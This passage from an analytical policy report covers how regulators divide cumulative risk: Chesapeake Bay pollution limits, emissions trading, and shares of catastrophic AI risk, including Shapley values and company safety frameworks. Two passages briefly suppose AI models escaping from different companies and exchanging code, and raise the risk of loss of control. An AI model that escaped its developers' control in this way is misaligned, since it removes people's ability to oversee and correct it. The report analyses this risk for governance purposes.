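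Most satellites should do better than the rule requires, because companies can design them to burn up almost completely. How much better is disputed. In a 2023 report to Congress, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that by 2035 falling debris from large groups of satellites could hurt or kill 0.6 people a year, if companies launched everything they planned and parts of SpaceX's Starlink satellites survived re-entry. SpaceX called the analysis badly wrong and said its satellites burn up entirely, but it later acknowledged that a piece of one had landed on a farm in Canada.

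Risks from satellites are much easier to add together than risks from chemicals, because they all concern the same kind of injury and expected casualties can be summed even if the accidents are related. The rule, however, applies to each satellite separately. An American limit on the total would not cover satellites that other countries license, so it would need either an international agreement or an allowance for those satellites.

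### A railway and the oil it would carry

Sometimes the law allows an authority to ignore sources of risk that it could identify. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires US federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it, but does not forbid harmful projects. For decades, a regulation required agencies to consider cumulative effects, meaning the project's effects together with those of other past, present and foreseeable actions, whoever was responsible for them. The White House withdrew that regulation in 2025.

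The Supreme Court narrowed the required studies further on May 29, 2025. The federal Surface Transportation Board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. A lower court ruled that the board should have looked more closely at the drilling the railway would encourage and the refining that would follow. But the Supreme Court held that the board did not have to consider the effects of projects "separate in time or place" from the railway, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*.

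The eight justices who took part agreed on the result but split five to three on the reasons (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Supreme Court Narrows Scope of NEPA Review*, 2025). Agencies may also leave out the effects of projects they do not control (Kranz and Perls, *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, 2025). Courts must now defer substantially to an agency's environmental study, so opponents of a project will find it harder to challenge what the agency left out.

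Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven County Opinion* (2025) examines the two steps of the court's argument. The first step, that the law requires a study of the project the agency is being asked to approve, is sensible. The second is that a separate project breaks the chain of legal causation between the first project and the harm. This is harder to accept here, since the railway's main purpose was to carry oil from wells that companies would drill partly because the railway existed.

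The better argument for the ruling is the practical one that the board regulates railways and cannot stop anyone from opening a well or a refinery, and that its study already ran to more than 3,600 pages. This is a good reason not to make a railway regulator estimate the combined effect of all the projects, but someone else then has to do it. If the agencies that approve the wells and refineries also treat the other projects as separate, each study could find a modest effect and none would estimate the total.

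Under the ruling, agencies can still study more than the minimum, as the American College of Environmental Lawyers points out. The ruling also does not seem to excuse an agency from describing the pollution already in a river when it considers a new factory there, because that pollution affects how much harm the factory would do. But the agency can now more easily leave out the effects of other factories that might be built later.

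### Who has to cut?

Even with a complete assessment, a regulator still has to choose how to reduce the total. In the example with a hazard index of 1.2, the regulator has to remove at least 0.2. It could cut the largest exposure from 0.5 to 0.3, reduce all three by a sixth, or ban whichever chemical is newest. Each option would bring the index down to 1 or less, but different companies would bear the costs.

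Toxicology cannot determine which sources of a combined risk regulators should cut. One chemical may be cheap to replace while another protects a crop that has no other defense, and a company that has already reduced its emissions may object to making the same cuts as a company that has done nothing. The 1996 pesticide law requires total exposure to be safe but does not rank the pesticides that contribute to it. Regulators who have limited the total pollution entering a river or the air have had to decide how much each polluter may contribute.

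## How does a limit on total pollution become a limit on each polluter?

A regulator that knows how much pollution a river or region can take still has to divide that total into limits for particular sewage plants, farms and factories. Under American water law, officials make the division. Cap and trade lets polluters buy and sell their shares. Segerson's charge on a lake's total pollution works even if nobody knows who released what, but a cap requires a figure for every polluter.

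### A daily limit for a body of water

Under the US Clean Water Act of 1972, a state decides what each river or lake should be fit for, such as swimming or fishing, and sets standards for the water. If limits on individual discharge pipes are not enough to meet them, the state must calculate a total maximum daily load, the most of a pollutant that the water can receive and still meet the standard. If the EPA rejects the state's figure, it has to set one itself, as Ambro (2015) explains in *American Farm Bureau Federation v. EPA*. The EPA defines the total as a sum:

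total maximum daily load = allocations to point sources + allocations to diffuse sources + margin of safety

A point source is a distinct place where pollution enters the water, such as a sewage plant's drainpipe. Diffuse sources include runoff from farms and roads, and the calculation groups natural sources with them. The margin covers uncertainty about how the water will respond.

Suppose a lake can take 100 tonnes of phosphorus a year. The regulator reserves 10 tonnes as a safety margin and expects 50 from farms and forests. That leaves 40 for three sewage plants that now release 60, so the plants have to cut their pollution by a third. If the farms and forests release 70 tonnes instead of 50, the lake will receive 110 even if every plant obeys its limit.

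A sewage plant's allocation normally becomes a condition of its discharge permit, according to EPA's *Overview of Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)*. Most farms need no such permit, and the EPA cannot regulate diffuse sources directly, so states rely on subsidies, voluntary programs and their own rules. This makes the allocations for diffuse sources the hardest to enforce. They are also the least certain, and can be very rough, because the federal definition, reproduced in J. J. Keller Compliance Network's *130.2 Definitions*, allows anything from reasonably accurate estimates to "gross allotments".

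### Dividing the Chesapeake Bay

The rivers that feed the Chesapeake Bay drain parts of six states and the District of Columbia. Nitrogen and phosphorus from sewage, farms and streets feed algal blooms that use up the oxygen fish need. In 2010 the EPA limited the nitrogen from this area to 185.9 million pounds a year, a cut of 25%. The EPA's *Chesapeake Bay TMDL Executive Summary* (2010) allocates 73.9 million pounds to Pennsylvania, 53.4 million to Virginia and 39.1 million to Maryland. New York, West Virginia, Delaware and the District of Columbia share the other 19.5 million. The EPA allowed another 15.7 million pounds for nitrogen that falls from the air directly onto the bay.

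For nitrogen, the agency relied on cautious assumptions, such as basing the total on four parts of the bay that were especially hard to clean up, rather than setting aside a fixed margin of safety.

EPA's *Chesapeake Bay TMDL* (2010) explains how the agency worked out the shares. EPA first used computer models to estimate how much each pound of pollution affected oxygen in the worst parts of the bay. For nitrogen, the scores ran from 9.39 for sewage plants in Maryland's part of the Susquehanna basin to 0.06 for West Virginia's small part of the James basin. The James enters near the mouth of the bay, where currents carry much of its pollution out to sea.

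The EPA then compared a world with no pollution controls with one in which everybody used every available control. For a large sewage plant, that meant 18 milligrams of nitrogen per liter of treated water in the first case and 3 in the second. Areas with high scores had to achieve 90% of the possible reduction:

18 − 0.90 × (18 − 3) = 4.5 milligrams per liter

An area with a score close to zero had to achieve only 67%, or 8 milligrams per liter. For farms and other sources, the range was 56% to 76%. Sewage plants faced higher percentages because the agency thought they could achieve more. Each state could still divide its total differently, for example by asking more of farms and less of sewage plants.

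This method deals fairly well with the complaint that equal cuts punish whoever acted early. The EPA measured every state's cuts from a hypothetical scenario in which no state had pollution controls, so a state that had already improved its sewage plants got credit for doing so.

The EPA tried many options for the gap between the areas whose farms had the most and least effect on the bay, and chose 20 points because that option had the most support among the states. Science did not determine the number. After more than two years of talks, New York and West Virginia still had not agreed to the method. The EPA used it anyway, with some adjustments to their shares.

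Farm and building groups sued, arguing that a "total" load could only be a single number and that the EPA had no power to divide it or set target dates. A federal appeals court ruled for the agency in 2015, reasoning that a total can also be a sum of parts. Judge Ambro acknowledged that any solution would create "winners and losers", and counted farms and rural counties among the losers. The court deferred to the EPA's reading of an ambiguous law, a practice that the US Supreme Court ended in 2024. The 2015 ruling still stands, but a court hearing the argument for the first time today might be less willing to accept the EPA's reading.

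### A missed deadline

The EPA wanted every necessary measure in place by 2025. Chesapeake Bay Program's *Chesapeake Bay watershed jurisdictions continue working toward nitrogen and phosphorus goals* estimates that by then the states had achieved all of the planned reduction in sediment, 90% of that in phosphorus and 57% of that in nitrogen. Nitrogen fell from 297.1 million pounds in 2009 to 252.7 million, against a goal of 219.5 million. These figures come from a newer model, so they are not comparable with the 2010 limits. SEJ's *Decades Later, Big Gap Persists For Key Chesapeake Bay Pollution Goals* (2026) notes that the cleanup's leaders have missed all three of their deadlines for nutrients.

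Sewage plants, whose limits are enforceable, account for 64% of the nitrogen reduction since 2009. Farms and city runoff contributed more of the reduction than sewage plants between 2020 and 2025, but they also account for most of the reduction still needed. Maryland has achieved 99% of its nitrogen reduction and West Virginia all of it, while Virginia reports 91% in its *2025 Chesapeake Bay and Virginia Waters Clean-Up Plan*. Pennsylvania, New York and Delaware had not even met their sediment targets in 2024, according to ChesapeakeProgress' *Watershed Implementation Plans*.

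If a state falls behind on reducing farm pollution, the EPA can demand deeper cuts from its sewage plants. This puts pressure on the state, but it punishes the polluters the agency can regulate and gives farmers no direct reason to pollute less.

The bay is in somewhat better condition. Its latest health report card gave it a C+, its best grade in 40 years (Spiegel, 2026, *Chesapeake Bay gets its best grade in 40 years*), although the Chesapeake Bay Program had found water quality little changed a year earlier (2025, *Chesapeake Bay Water Quality Shows Mixed Results*). The states will work toward the old targets until 2030, and then toward revised ones by 2040. It is less certain that the partnership will last that long. Azhar (2026), in *Chesapeake Bay Restoration Obstructed by Federal Policy Shift, Tribal Withdrawal*, describes doubts about its future after an executive order from President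 Trump and a breakdown in relations with seven Virginia tribes. Federal regulators said in November that they were not backing out (Willis, 2026, *After Trump order targeted Chesapeake Bay cleanup, feds say they remain committed*).

### The same limit for half the price

The EPA spent years estimating what each part of the Chesapeake region could reasonably do to cut pollution. A regulator using cap and trade does not need such estimates. It sets a limit on total emissions, creates an allowance for each tonne, distributes the allowances and measures each polluter's emissions. At the end of the year, each polluter hands in enough allowances to cover its emissions or pays a penalty.

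Suppose an old cement works and a new one each emit 100 tonnes of a pollutant, and a regulator caps the total at 120. The old works can reduce its emissions for $10 a tonne. The new one has already made the cheap improvements, so its next ones cost $30 a tonne. If the regulator orders each to cut 40 tonnes, the total cost is:

40 × $10 + 40 × $30 = $1,600

Suppose the regulator gives each works 60 tradable allowances instead. The old works cuts its emissions from 100 tonnes to 20 and sells its 40 spare allowances to the new works, which continues to emit 100 tonnes. Total emissions are still 120 tonnes, but the cuts cost only $800.

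Both works gain at any price between $10 and $30. At $20, the old works earns back all $800 it spent, while the new works pays $800 for allowances instead of $1,200 for its own cuts.

### Sulfur dioxide from American power plants

Congress created the best-known early system in 1990 to reduce acid rain, which forms partly from the sulfur dioxide that coal plants release. The system capped power plants' sulfur dioxide emissions at 8.95 million tons a year from 2010, about half of what they released in 1980. It began in 1995 with 110 of the dirtiest plants and added most of the others in 2000.

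The EPA gives away nearly all the allowances, each of which covers one ton. The basic formula since 2000 multiplies the fuel a plant burned in the late 1980s by a standard rate of 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat. A plant that had burned 50 million of those units a year would receive:

50 million × 1.2 pounds = 60 million pounds = 30,000 tons

A plant that had burned especially dirty coal got no extra allowances for it, although Congress added many exceptions for particular states and companies.

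Monitors in the chimneys measure emissions continuously. Plants can save unused allowances for later years. For each missing allowance, a plant pays a fine of $2,000, adjusted for inflation since 1990, and loses an allowance from a later year. In the 1990s an allowance usually cost less than about $200, so buying one was much cheaper than paying the fine.

Emissions fell from 15.7 million tons in 1990 to 8.9 million in 2007, three years before the final cap took effect, and to less than 1 million by 2020. Trading caused only part of the decline. Railroad deregulation had made low-sulfur coal from Wyoming cheaper to transport, and other regulations and cheap natural gas later reduced emissions much further. The cap is still 8.95 million tons, so it no longer limits any polluter's emissions.

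### Carbon dioxide in Europe

The EU Emissions Trading System began in 2005 and covers power stations, heavy industry, flights within Europe and, since 2024, large ships. Together these sources produce roughly 40% of the EU's greenhouse gas emissions.

At first each government proposed its own national total, and most were too generous. The first emissions figures, published in 2006, showed that companies had more allowances than they needed, and the price fell from about €30 a tonne to almost nothing by the end of 2007. The EU has set a single cap since 2013. Under a 2023 reform, the cap falls each year by 4.3% of a fixed baseline, and by 4.4% from 2028, so that covered emissions in 2030 will be 62% below their 2005 level. The cap for 2024 was about 1.39 billion tonnes.

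A company usually calculates its emissions from how much fuel it burns and the fuel's carbon content, and an independent verifier checks the result. A company that has too few allowances pays €100, adjusted for inflation, for each missing one and still has to supply it.

By 2024, emissions from power stations and industry were about half their 2005 level. Some of that drop came from recessions and from subsidies for wind and solar power. Jonathan Colmer and colleagues compared French manufacturers inside and outside the system and found in 2024 that it had reduced emissions at the regulated companies by 14% to 16%, with no detectable loss of business.

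### Who should get the allowances?

A regulator can distribute allowances according to past emissions, by a performance benchmark or at auction. A benchmark gives every company the same number of allowances per unit of output. Suppose the new cement works makes twice as much cement as the old one, so it gets 80 allowances under a benchmark and the old works gets 40. The table shows what each would pay in total for cuts and allowances if the allowance price were $10. A competitive market would reach that price because the old works can always make another cut at that cost.

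| Method | Free allowances (old, new) | Old works pays | New works pays | Government receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past emissions | 60, 60 | $400 | $400 | $0 |
| Benchmark | 40, 80 | $600 | $200 | $0 |
| Auction | 0, 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,200 |

Under every method, the old works makes all the cuts, and they cost $800. The choice of method affects who pays, so companies fight hard over it.

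Distributing allowances by past emissions favors established polluters, especially those that have done little to clean up, and gives nothing to a company that opens later. Its main advantage is that the companies with the most to lose are less likely to oppose the cap. A benchmark favors efficient producers. The EU bases its benchmarks on the cleanest 10% of plants making each product, so most plants have to buy some allowances or cut their emissions. An auction favors the public, which receives the money, and treats newcomers and established companies alike.

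Free allowances do not necessarily keep prices down for customers. European power companies received most of their allowances free before 2013 but raised electricity prices anyway, because they could have sold every allowance they used. They now have to buy nearly all their allowances. Auctions seem best for industries like electricity, whose customers cannot easily switch to foreign suppliers. Free allowances based on benchmarks are easier to defend for a cement works that competes with imports.

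### Pollution that moves

A cap limits the total but not where the pollution ends up. If the old cement works were in open country and the new one in a city, trading would leave the city's emissions at 100 tonnes, whereas equal cuts would have reduced them to 60.

When power plants traded sulfur dioxide allowances, plants in the West sold them to plants in the East, where more people breathed the pollution. The economists Chan, Chupp, Cropper and Muller estimated in 2018 that trading saved about $210 million in 2002 but caused $2.4 billion more damage to health than if every plant had kept to its own allowances. The program's total reduction in pollution still brought health benefits far larger than that damage, but the estimate suggests that a different trading rule could have saved more lives.

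One remedy is to also keep local limits, which plants cannot exceed by buying allowances. Another is to require more allowances for a tonne of pollution that does more damage. In 2008 a federal appeals court struck down an EPA plan for further trading between states, partly because it did not ensure that each state would stop polluting its neighbors. The EPA's replacement restricted trading across state lines, and the price of the original allowances fell to less than a dollar.

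Pollution can also move outside the capped area, which economists call leakage. Suppose the new cement works closes and a foreign plant with the same emissions replaces it. The old works can now obtain enough allowances to keep emitting 100 tonnes. The regulator would report that emissions had fallen from 200 tonnes to 100, but the world total would still be 200.

Free allowances reduce a company's incentive to move, provided that it loses them when it closes. The EU is gradually replacing them with a border charge for goods such as cement and steel. Importers have owed this charge since January 2026, and it depends on the goods' emissions and the EU's allowance price. It protects European producers at home but not in export markets. Leakage has so far been less of a problem than many companies predicted, and Colmer and colleagues found no sign that French manufacturers had moved their emissions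 elsewhere. However, most of the companies they studied had free allowances and faced low allowance prices, so the results may not hold for a stricter cap.

### Too many allowances and false readings

A cap set above actual emissions does not reduce pollution, as the EU found in 2007. The problem returned after the 2008 financial crisis, when factories produced less and the surplus of unused allowances grew to about 2 billion. Some surplus is harmless or even useful, because plants that save allowances by cutting emissions early prevent pollution sooner, but a surplus from a recession or a poor forecast only makes later pollution cheaper. Since 2019 the EU has withheld allowances from auction when too many are unused. California instead sets a minimum price at its auctions.

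Trading also gives companies a reason to falsify readings, because a company that hides a tonne of pollution can sell an allowance. Chimney monitors make this difficult for sulfur dioxide, but many systems depend on inspectors whom the polluters pay. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat, in an experiment published in 2013. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution. European companies still choose and pay their own verifiers, although these verifiers can check fuel bills, which are harder to fake than pollution readings.

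Credits for reductions outside a cap are even easier to abuse. European companies could once use credits from foreign chemical plants that destroyed a powerful greenhouse gas, and some of those plants apparently produced more of the gas to be paid for destroying it. The EU banned these credits in 2013. The Chesapeake states have a milder version of this problem, since their progress on farm pollution is largely a model's estimate of what the reported measures should achieve. A sewage plant that bought reductions from a farm would be using these estimates to offset pollution that had been measured.

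### When one unit can do all the damage

Trading works best for a pollutant like carbon dioxide, because a tonne of it has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it. If the seller emits one tonne less and the buyer emits one tonne more, the total harm stays the same.

In the Chesapeake, by contrast, the harm from a pound of nitrogen depends on where it is released. By the EPA's scores, a pound from a Virginia sewage plant on the lower Potomac does about seven times as much harm as a pound from one on the lower James (5.54 ÷ 0.79). The EPA therefore let states shift pollution between their rivers only at specified exchange ratios. At a ratio of one to seven, Virginia could allow one more pound on the Potomac if it cut seven pounds on the James.

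Exchange ratios cannot fix a permit system in which a single unit could cause the whole disaster. Suppose a regulator issued 120 tradable permits, each allowing a laboratory to keep one sample of a deadly virus. Even if every laboratory obeyed the cap, one escaped sample could start the same epidemic as all 120. Giving up a permit afterwards would not make up for the epidemic, whereas a factory that emits one tonne too many does only a little extra harm and can make up for it the next year.

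The danger also depends on who holds the sample. If a careful laboratory sold its permit to a careless one, the number of samples would stay the same but the risk would rise. A cap on the computing power used for AI would have a similar weakness if a carelessly run model could be as dangerous as a much larger one. The regulator could instead cap the total probability of an escape and let laboratories trade shares of it, but it would first have to measure each laboratory's risk.

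## Can a catastrophic AI risk be divided into shares?

Each polluter's share of the Chesapeake's pollution limit or the EU's carbon cap is an amount regulators can measure, such as pounds of nitrogen or tonnes of carbon dioxide. Catastrophic AI risk has no such unit. The closest equivalent is the total probability of a catastrophe, which is awkward to divide because each developer's contribution can depend on what the others do.

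This hardly matters for independent accidents, because a regulator can attribute about a fifth of the 4.9% total in the running example to each of the five companies.

Misuse is different when several models could help with the same crime. A terrorist group that wants help designing a virus needs only one capable model with weak safeguards. Once one is available, a second and third make an attack only a little more likely, so the total risk is less than the sum of the risks each model would create by itself.

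Models can also make one another more dangerous, so the total risk can be greater than the sum of their separate risks. Two models with different strengths may help an attacker more than either could alone, and models that escaped from different companies might exchange code.

A developer can also add to the danger by pressuring its rivals to cut their testing short, and it is hard to decide whose share should include that extra risk. The rivals chose to cut the testing short, but they would not have done so without the pressure. Assigning all of the extra risk to both sides would count it twice.

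### Three identical developers

Suppose three identical developers offer models that could help with the same kind of attack. If only one were in business, the yearly chance of a catastrophe would be 4%. With two it would be 5%, and with all three it is 6%. Each developer can correctly say that the risk would still be 5% without it, so its marginal risk is 1 percentage point. But the three marginal risks add up to only 3 percentage points, which leaves half of the total risk unassigned.

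Now suppose the models are more dangerous in combination, so that one developer creates a 1% risk, two create 4% and three create 9%. Removing any one of the three would cut the risk from 9% to 4%, so each has a marginal risk of 5%. These add up to 15%, far more than the total risk of 9%. The shares of climate damage that added up to 190% had the same flaw.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, avoids both errors. It is a party's average marginal contribution over every order in which the parties could have joined. Three developers could have joined in six orders, and each of them comes first in two, second in two and third in two. In the first example, the first developer to arrive adds 4 percentage points and the others add 1 each, so every developer's share is:

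(4 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3 = 2%

In the second example, the developers add 1, 3 and 5 points as they arrive:

(1 + 3 + 5) ÷ 3 = 3%

The shares now add up to 6% and 9%. Shares averaged over the orders always add up to the total, because the contributions in any single order do.

| | Models that can replace one another | Models that are worse together |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if a developer were alone | 4% each (sum 12%) | 1% each (sum 3%) |
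| Marginal risk | 1% each (sum 3%) | 5% each (sum 15%) |
| Shapley value | 2% each (sum 6%) | 3% each (sum 9%) |
| Actual total | 6% | 9% |

An inspector who studied each developer in isolation would worry more about the first group, although the second group creates the larger total.

The Shapley value is more useful when developers differ, since identical developers simply receive equal shares. Suppose developer A would create a 6% risk alone, B would create 3% alone, and together they create 7%. A adds 6 percentage points if it is counted first and 4 if it is counted second, so its share is the average, 5. B adds 3 or 1, so its share is 2.

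### The data that the Shapley value would need

To calculate the Shapley value, a regulator has to know the total risk for every possible combination of developers. Three developers require seven totals, five require 31, and ten require 1,023. Only one of these totals describes the actual industry, and the rest are guesses about what would have happened if some of the companies had never been founded.

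Tests could partly show how much each developer adds to the risk of misuse. An evaluator could give every model the same dangerous tasks and record which ones each can complete. If A's model can complete every task that B's can, B probably adds little. But the tests would not show how many people want to carry out an attack, or how many of them would find A's model if B's did not exist. No test can establish how much B would have spent on safety if A had never competed with it.

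The regulator also has to decide whether to measure a developer's contribution against a world without the developer or a world in which the developer is careful. Suppose a developer creates a 5% risk that would fall to 3% if it took every reasonable precaution. It adds 5 percentage points by the first measure and 2 by the second. The first fits strict liability and the second fits negligence, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either.

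The Shapley value can divide a risk into shares, but it doesn't determine who is at fault. Two developers could each have a 2% share even though one reported every failed test and the other hid its own. A company could also have a negative share if its presence made its rivals safer, so most AI companies would probably want to argue that they have this effect.

### Parfit's argument about sets of acts

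The British philosopher Derek Parfit offered a way to find fault without dividing it into shares. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined two people who shoot a third at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed, so neither person changed whether the victim died. Parfit argued that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. The set includes only the acts of the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, so a bystander is not to blame.

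On this view, each of the three developers in the first example may be acting wrongly even though its marginal risk is small, because together they create a 6% risk. Parfit extended the argument to large groups whose members each do imperceptible harm, but only if the members know the facts and believe that enough others will act the same way. AI companies follow one another's releases closely, so they could hardly claim ignorance.

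A leading objection, raised by the philosopher Frank Jackson in the 1990s, is that the group acts wrongly but its individual members may not be doing so. No single member can make everybody stop. If one person's stopping would not change the outcome but would have a downside, it is hard to see why that person ought to stop.

This objection seems strong when an act makes no difference, but that is rarely true of what AI developers do. In the first example, each developer adds one percentage point to the annual risk, which means an expected 10,000 deaths a year if the catastrophe would kill a million people. The objection does not apply to the second example, because the total risk would fall by more than half if any one developer withdrew.

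Parfit also warned against using shares to decide what to do. Suppose four people are needed to rescue 100 trapped miners, and a fifth is available to replace any of them. If you join the rescue, your share of the credit is 25 lives. If you go elsewhere, you can save 10 people on your own, and the replacement helps save the miners. Choosing the larger share means joining the rescue, but then 100 people survive instead of 110. Similarly, a Shapley value may be a fair basis for dividing a bill, but a government deciding which developer to restrict should ask how much restricting each one would reduce the total risk.

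### Companies that compare themselves with competitors

Most large AI companies have published a safety framework, which explains how they will test for dangerous capabilities and what precautions they will take. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, reviewed 13 of these frameworks in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). It found that at least six companies explicitly or implicitly considered a model's risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

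Meta's version, from February 2025, came close to a but-for test. A model reached the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. If two companies released equally dangerous models, neither model would reach the threshold, just as neither camper would be responsible for the burned lodge under a but-for test.

OpenAI's clause was more careful. It allowed OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only after OpenAI rigorously confirmed the facts and concluded that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully. OpenAI would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

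Companies may not be able to do even this reliably, because they often don't know what safeguards a competitor uses and have trouble assessing their own. Williams and colleagues argue that the total risk of misuse would stay the same only if attackers knew about the rival's weaker model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using both models together. The argument that total risk stays the same is even weaker for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault exposes more people to it.

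Small increases can also accumulate. Suppose each of six companies relaxes its safeguards once a year, adding 0.2 percentage points to the total risk. Each can call its own change negligible, but after three years the total has risen by 3.6 points. Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog in slowly heating water. They also describe a faster version, in which one careless company lowers its standards and the rest follow at once.

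A company that weakens its safeguards in this way may also increase its legal liability. It would find it hard to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable, because it had already recognized the risk and guarded against it.

Several of the companies have since revised their policies, with Anthropic making the largest change. By the time of GovAI's review, Google DeepMind had already removed a sentence that made its adoption of some precautions depend on what others did, although it could still lower security for a model no more capable than less secure public ones. It updated the policy again in April 2026, according to the page where Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the version without that sentence. OpenAI (2026) added a separate framework in May for new legal requirements but kept its older framework as the foundation of its approach.

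### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. This implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not make a model safe enough. Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, removed that implied promise. It also turned some of the old commitments into recommendations for the whole industry, including one for security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model.

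Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that the total risk is what matters to society, and that this risk depends on many developers. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

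The strength of this argument depends on how the risks combine. If the three developers' models can replace one another, a pause by one developer reduces the total risk only from 6% to 5%, and perhaps not at all if its customers move to a less careful rival. If the models are more dangerous together, the same pause reduces the total from 9% to 4%. A company that cites the first kind of risk to justify continuing should therefore have to show that the second kind is small.

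GovAI researchers were at first rather negative about the change but came to see it more favorably. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund object that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also argue that if the real problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

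Anthropic's old policy already had an escape clause that let the company lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. The policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, since admitting it could trigger a pause. Williams and Freund think it is better for the company to be honest about a promise it would probably not keep. They welcome the new risk reports, which explain why Anthropic decided to proceed and cover some models it uses only internally. They also note that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard. But Anthropic still mostly judges its own progress.

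The new policy does take the total risk into account. If Anthropic judges the whole industry's risk to be high but goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must explain the comparison with competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison is a major factor in the decision, the report must be approved by both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect its public mission.

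Anthropic also promises to delay development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. The second promise is weak because one careless competitor with such a model is enough to release Anthropic from it.

None of the four revisions since February has restored the old commitment, though one made clear that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. In late November it partly paused. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. A company can evidently pause without having promised to, but the public then has less basis for holding it to the pause if it changes its mind.

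### Compute, revenue, users and test results

Since nobody can measure each developer's risk directly, a regulator would need a stand-in that is easier to measure. Friedman's formula for a shared AI liability fund, for example, uses computing power, model size and revenue. The choice of stand-in could change the shares a great deal. Suppose the industry consisted of three developers with these invented figures:

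| | Share of computing power | Share of revenue | Share of known users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbot company | 45% | 40% | 90% |
| Supplier to businesses | 45% | 55% | 8% |
| Open-weight developer | 10% | 5% | 2% |

The open-weight developer has the smallest share in every column, but it might account for most of the risk of misuse because anyone can download its model, remove the safeguards and run it in private.

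The computing power used to train a model is relatively easy to measure, and a regulator can often forecast it before training begins. But in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call it a very imperfect proxy for risk, because it only roughly predicts a model's capabilities, which only roughly predict its risk. They would use it only to identify models that deserve a closer look.

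Revenue seems a worse basis for dividing responsibility, because a company that sells harmless accounting tools may earn more than one that gives away a dangerous model. Revenue does measure a company's ability to pay, which is useful for a compensation fund. The number of users is a reasonable guide to the risk of accidents in everyday use, such as bad medical advice. It is almost useless for estimating the risk of loss of control, which could begin with a model that only the company's own staff can use.

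Tested capability is the best of the four measures, because a model that cannot help to design a virus adds little to that risk. But test scores cannot simply be added together, because two models with the same score do not necessarily create twice the risk of one. The scores also leave out the safeguards around each model.

Testing is also difficult, as a recent dispute over one of Anthropic's thresholds shows. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if AI is plausibly a major reason why capabilities are improving at twice the normal rate, and this seems likely to lead to even faster progress. In August 2026, it reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the nonprofit evaluator METR examined the confidential figures and calculated a factor of 1.97. An error of less than 2% would have been enough to change whether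 the result reached two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the automated R&D threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not. On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. If experts with access to a company's private data find it this hard to judge whether a threshold has been crossed, a regulator could not use such a test to calculate precise shares of the risk for five competing companies.

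A regulator might do better to use different stand-ins for different risks, such as the number of users for everyday accidents, and capability together with the strength of safeguards for misuse. None of the four stand-ins measures the pressure that one developer puts on another.

### Laws that look at one developer at a time

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and summarize for the state the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, though Stelling, Murray and colleagues note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that it is unclear what counts as a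 violation.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a developer's model would "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This standard is easier to meet than a but-for test, so a developer could not escape it just by arguing that a rival's model would have served the attacker equally well. The law also disregards information that the public can already get elsewhere, unless the only other source is another AI model of the same general kind. Both provisions sensibly limit the excuse that somebody else was just as dangerous, but they don't limit the total risk. From 2027 a state agency will publish combined information about serious incidents, but this will cover only harm that has already happened.

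New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, now follows much the same approach. The bill legislators passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. Even under that ban, each model's risk would have been assessed separately.

The EU AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks at Union level" from their most capable general-purpose models. In practice, each company assesses its own models, so the requirement does not limit the total risk from all companies. Under the code of practice that accompanies the act, a company must decide whether the risk from its model is acceptable before going ahead, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on making that decision. The code appears to let companies consider competitors' open models when choosing security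 measures. According to Williams and colleagues, it is less clear whether companies may do the same for other safety measures.

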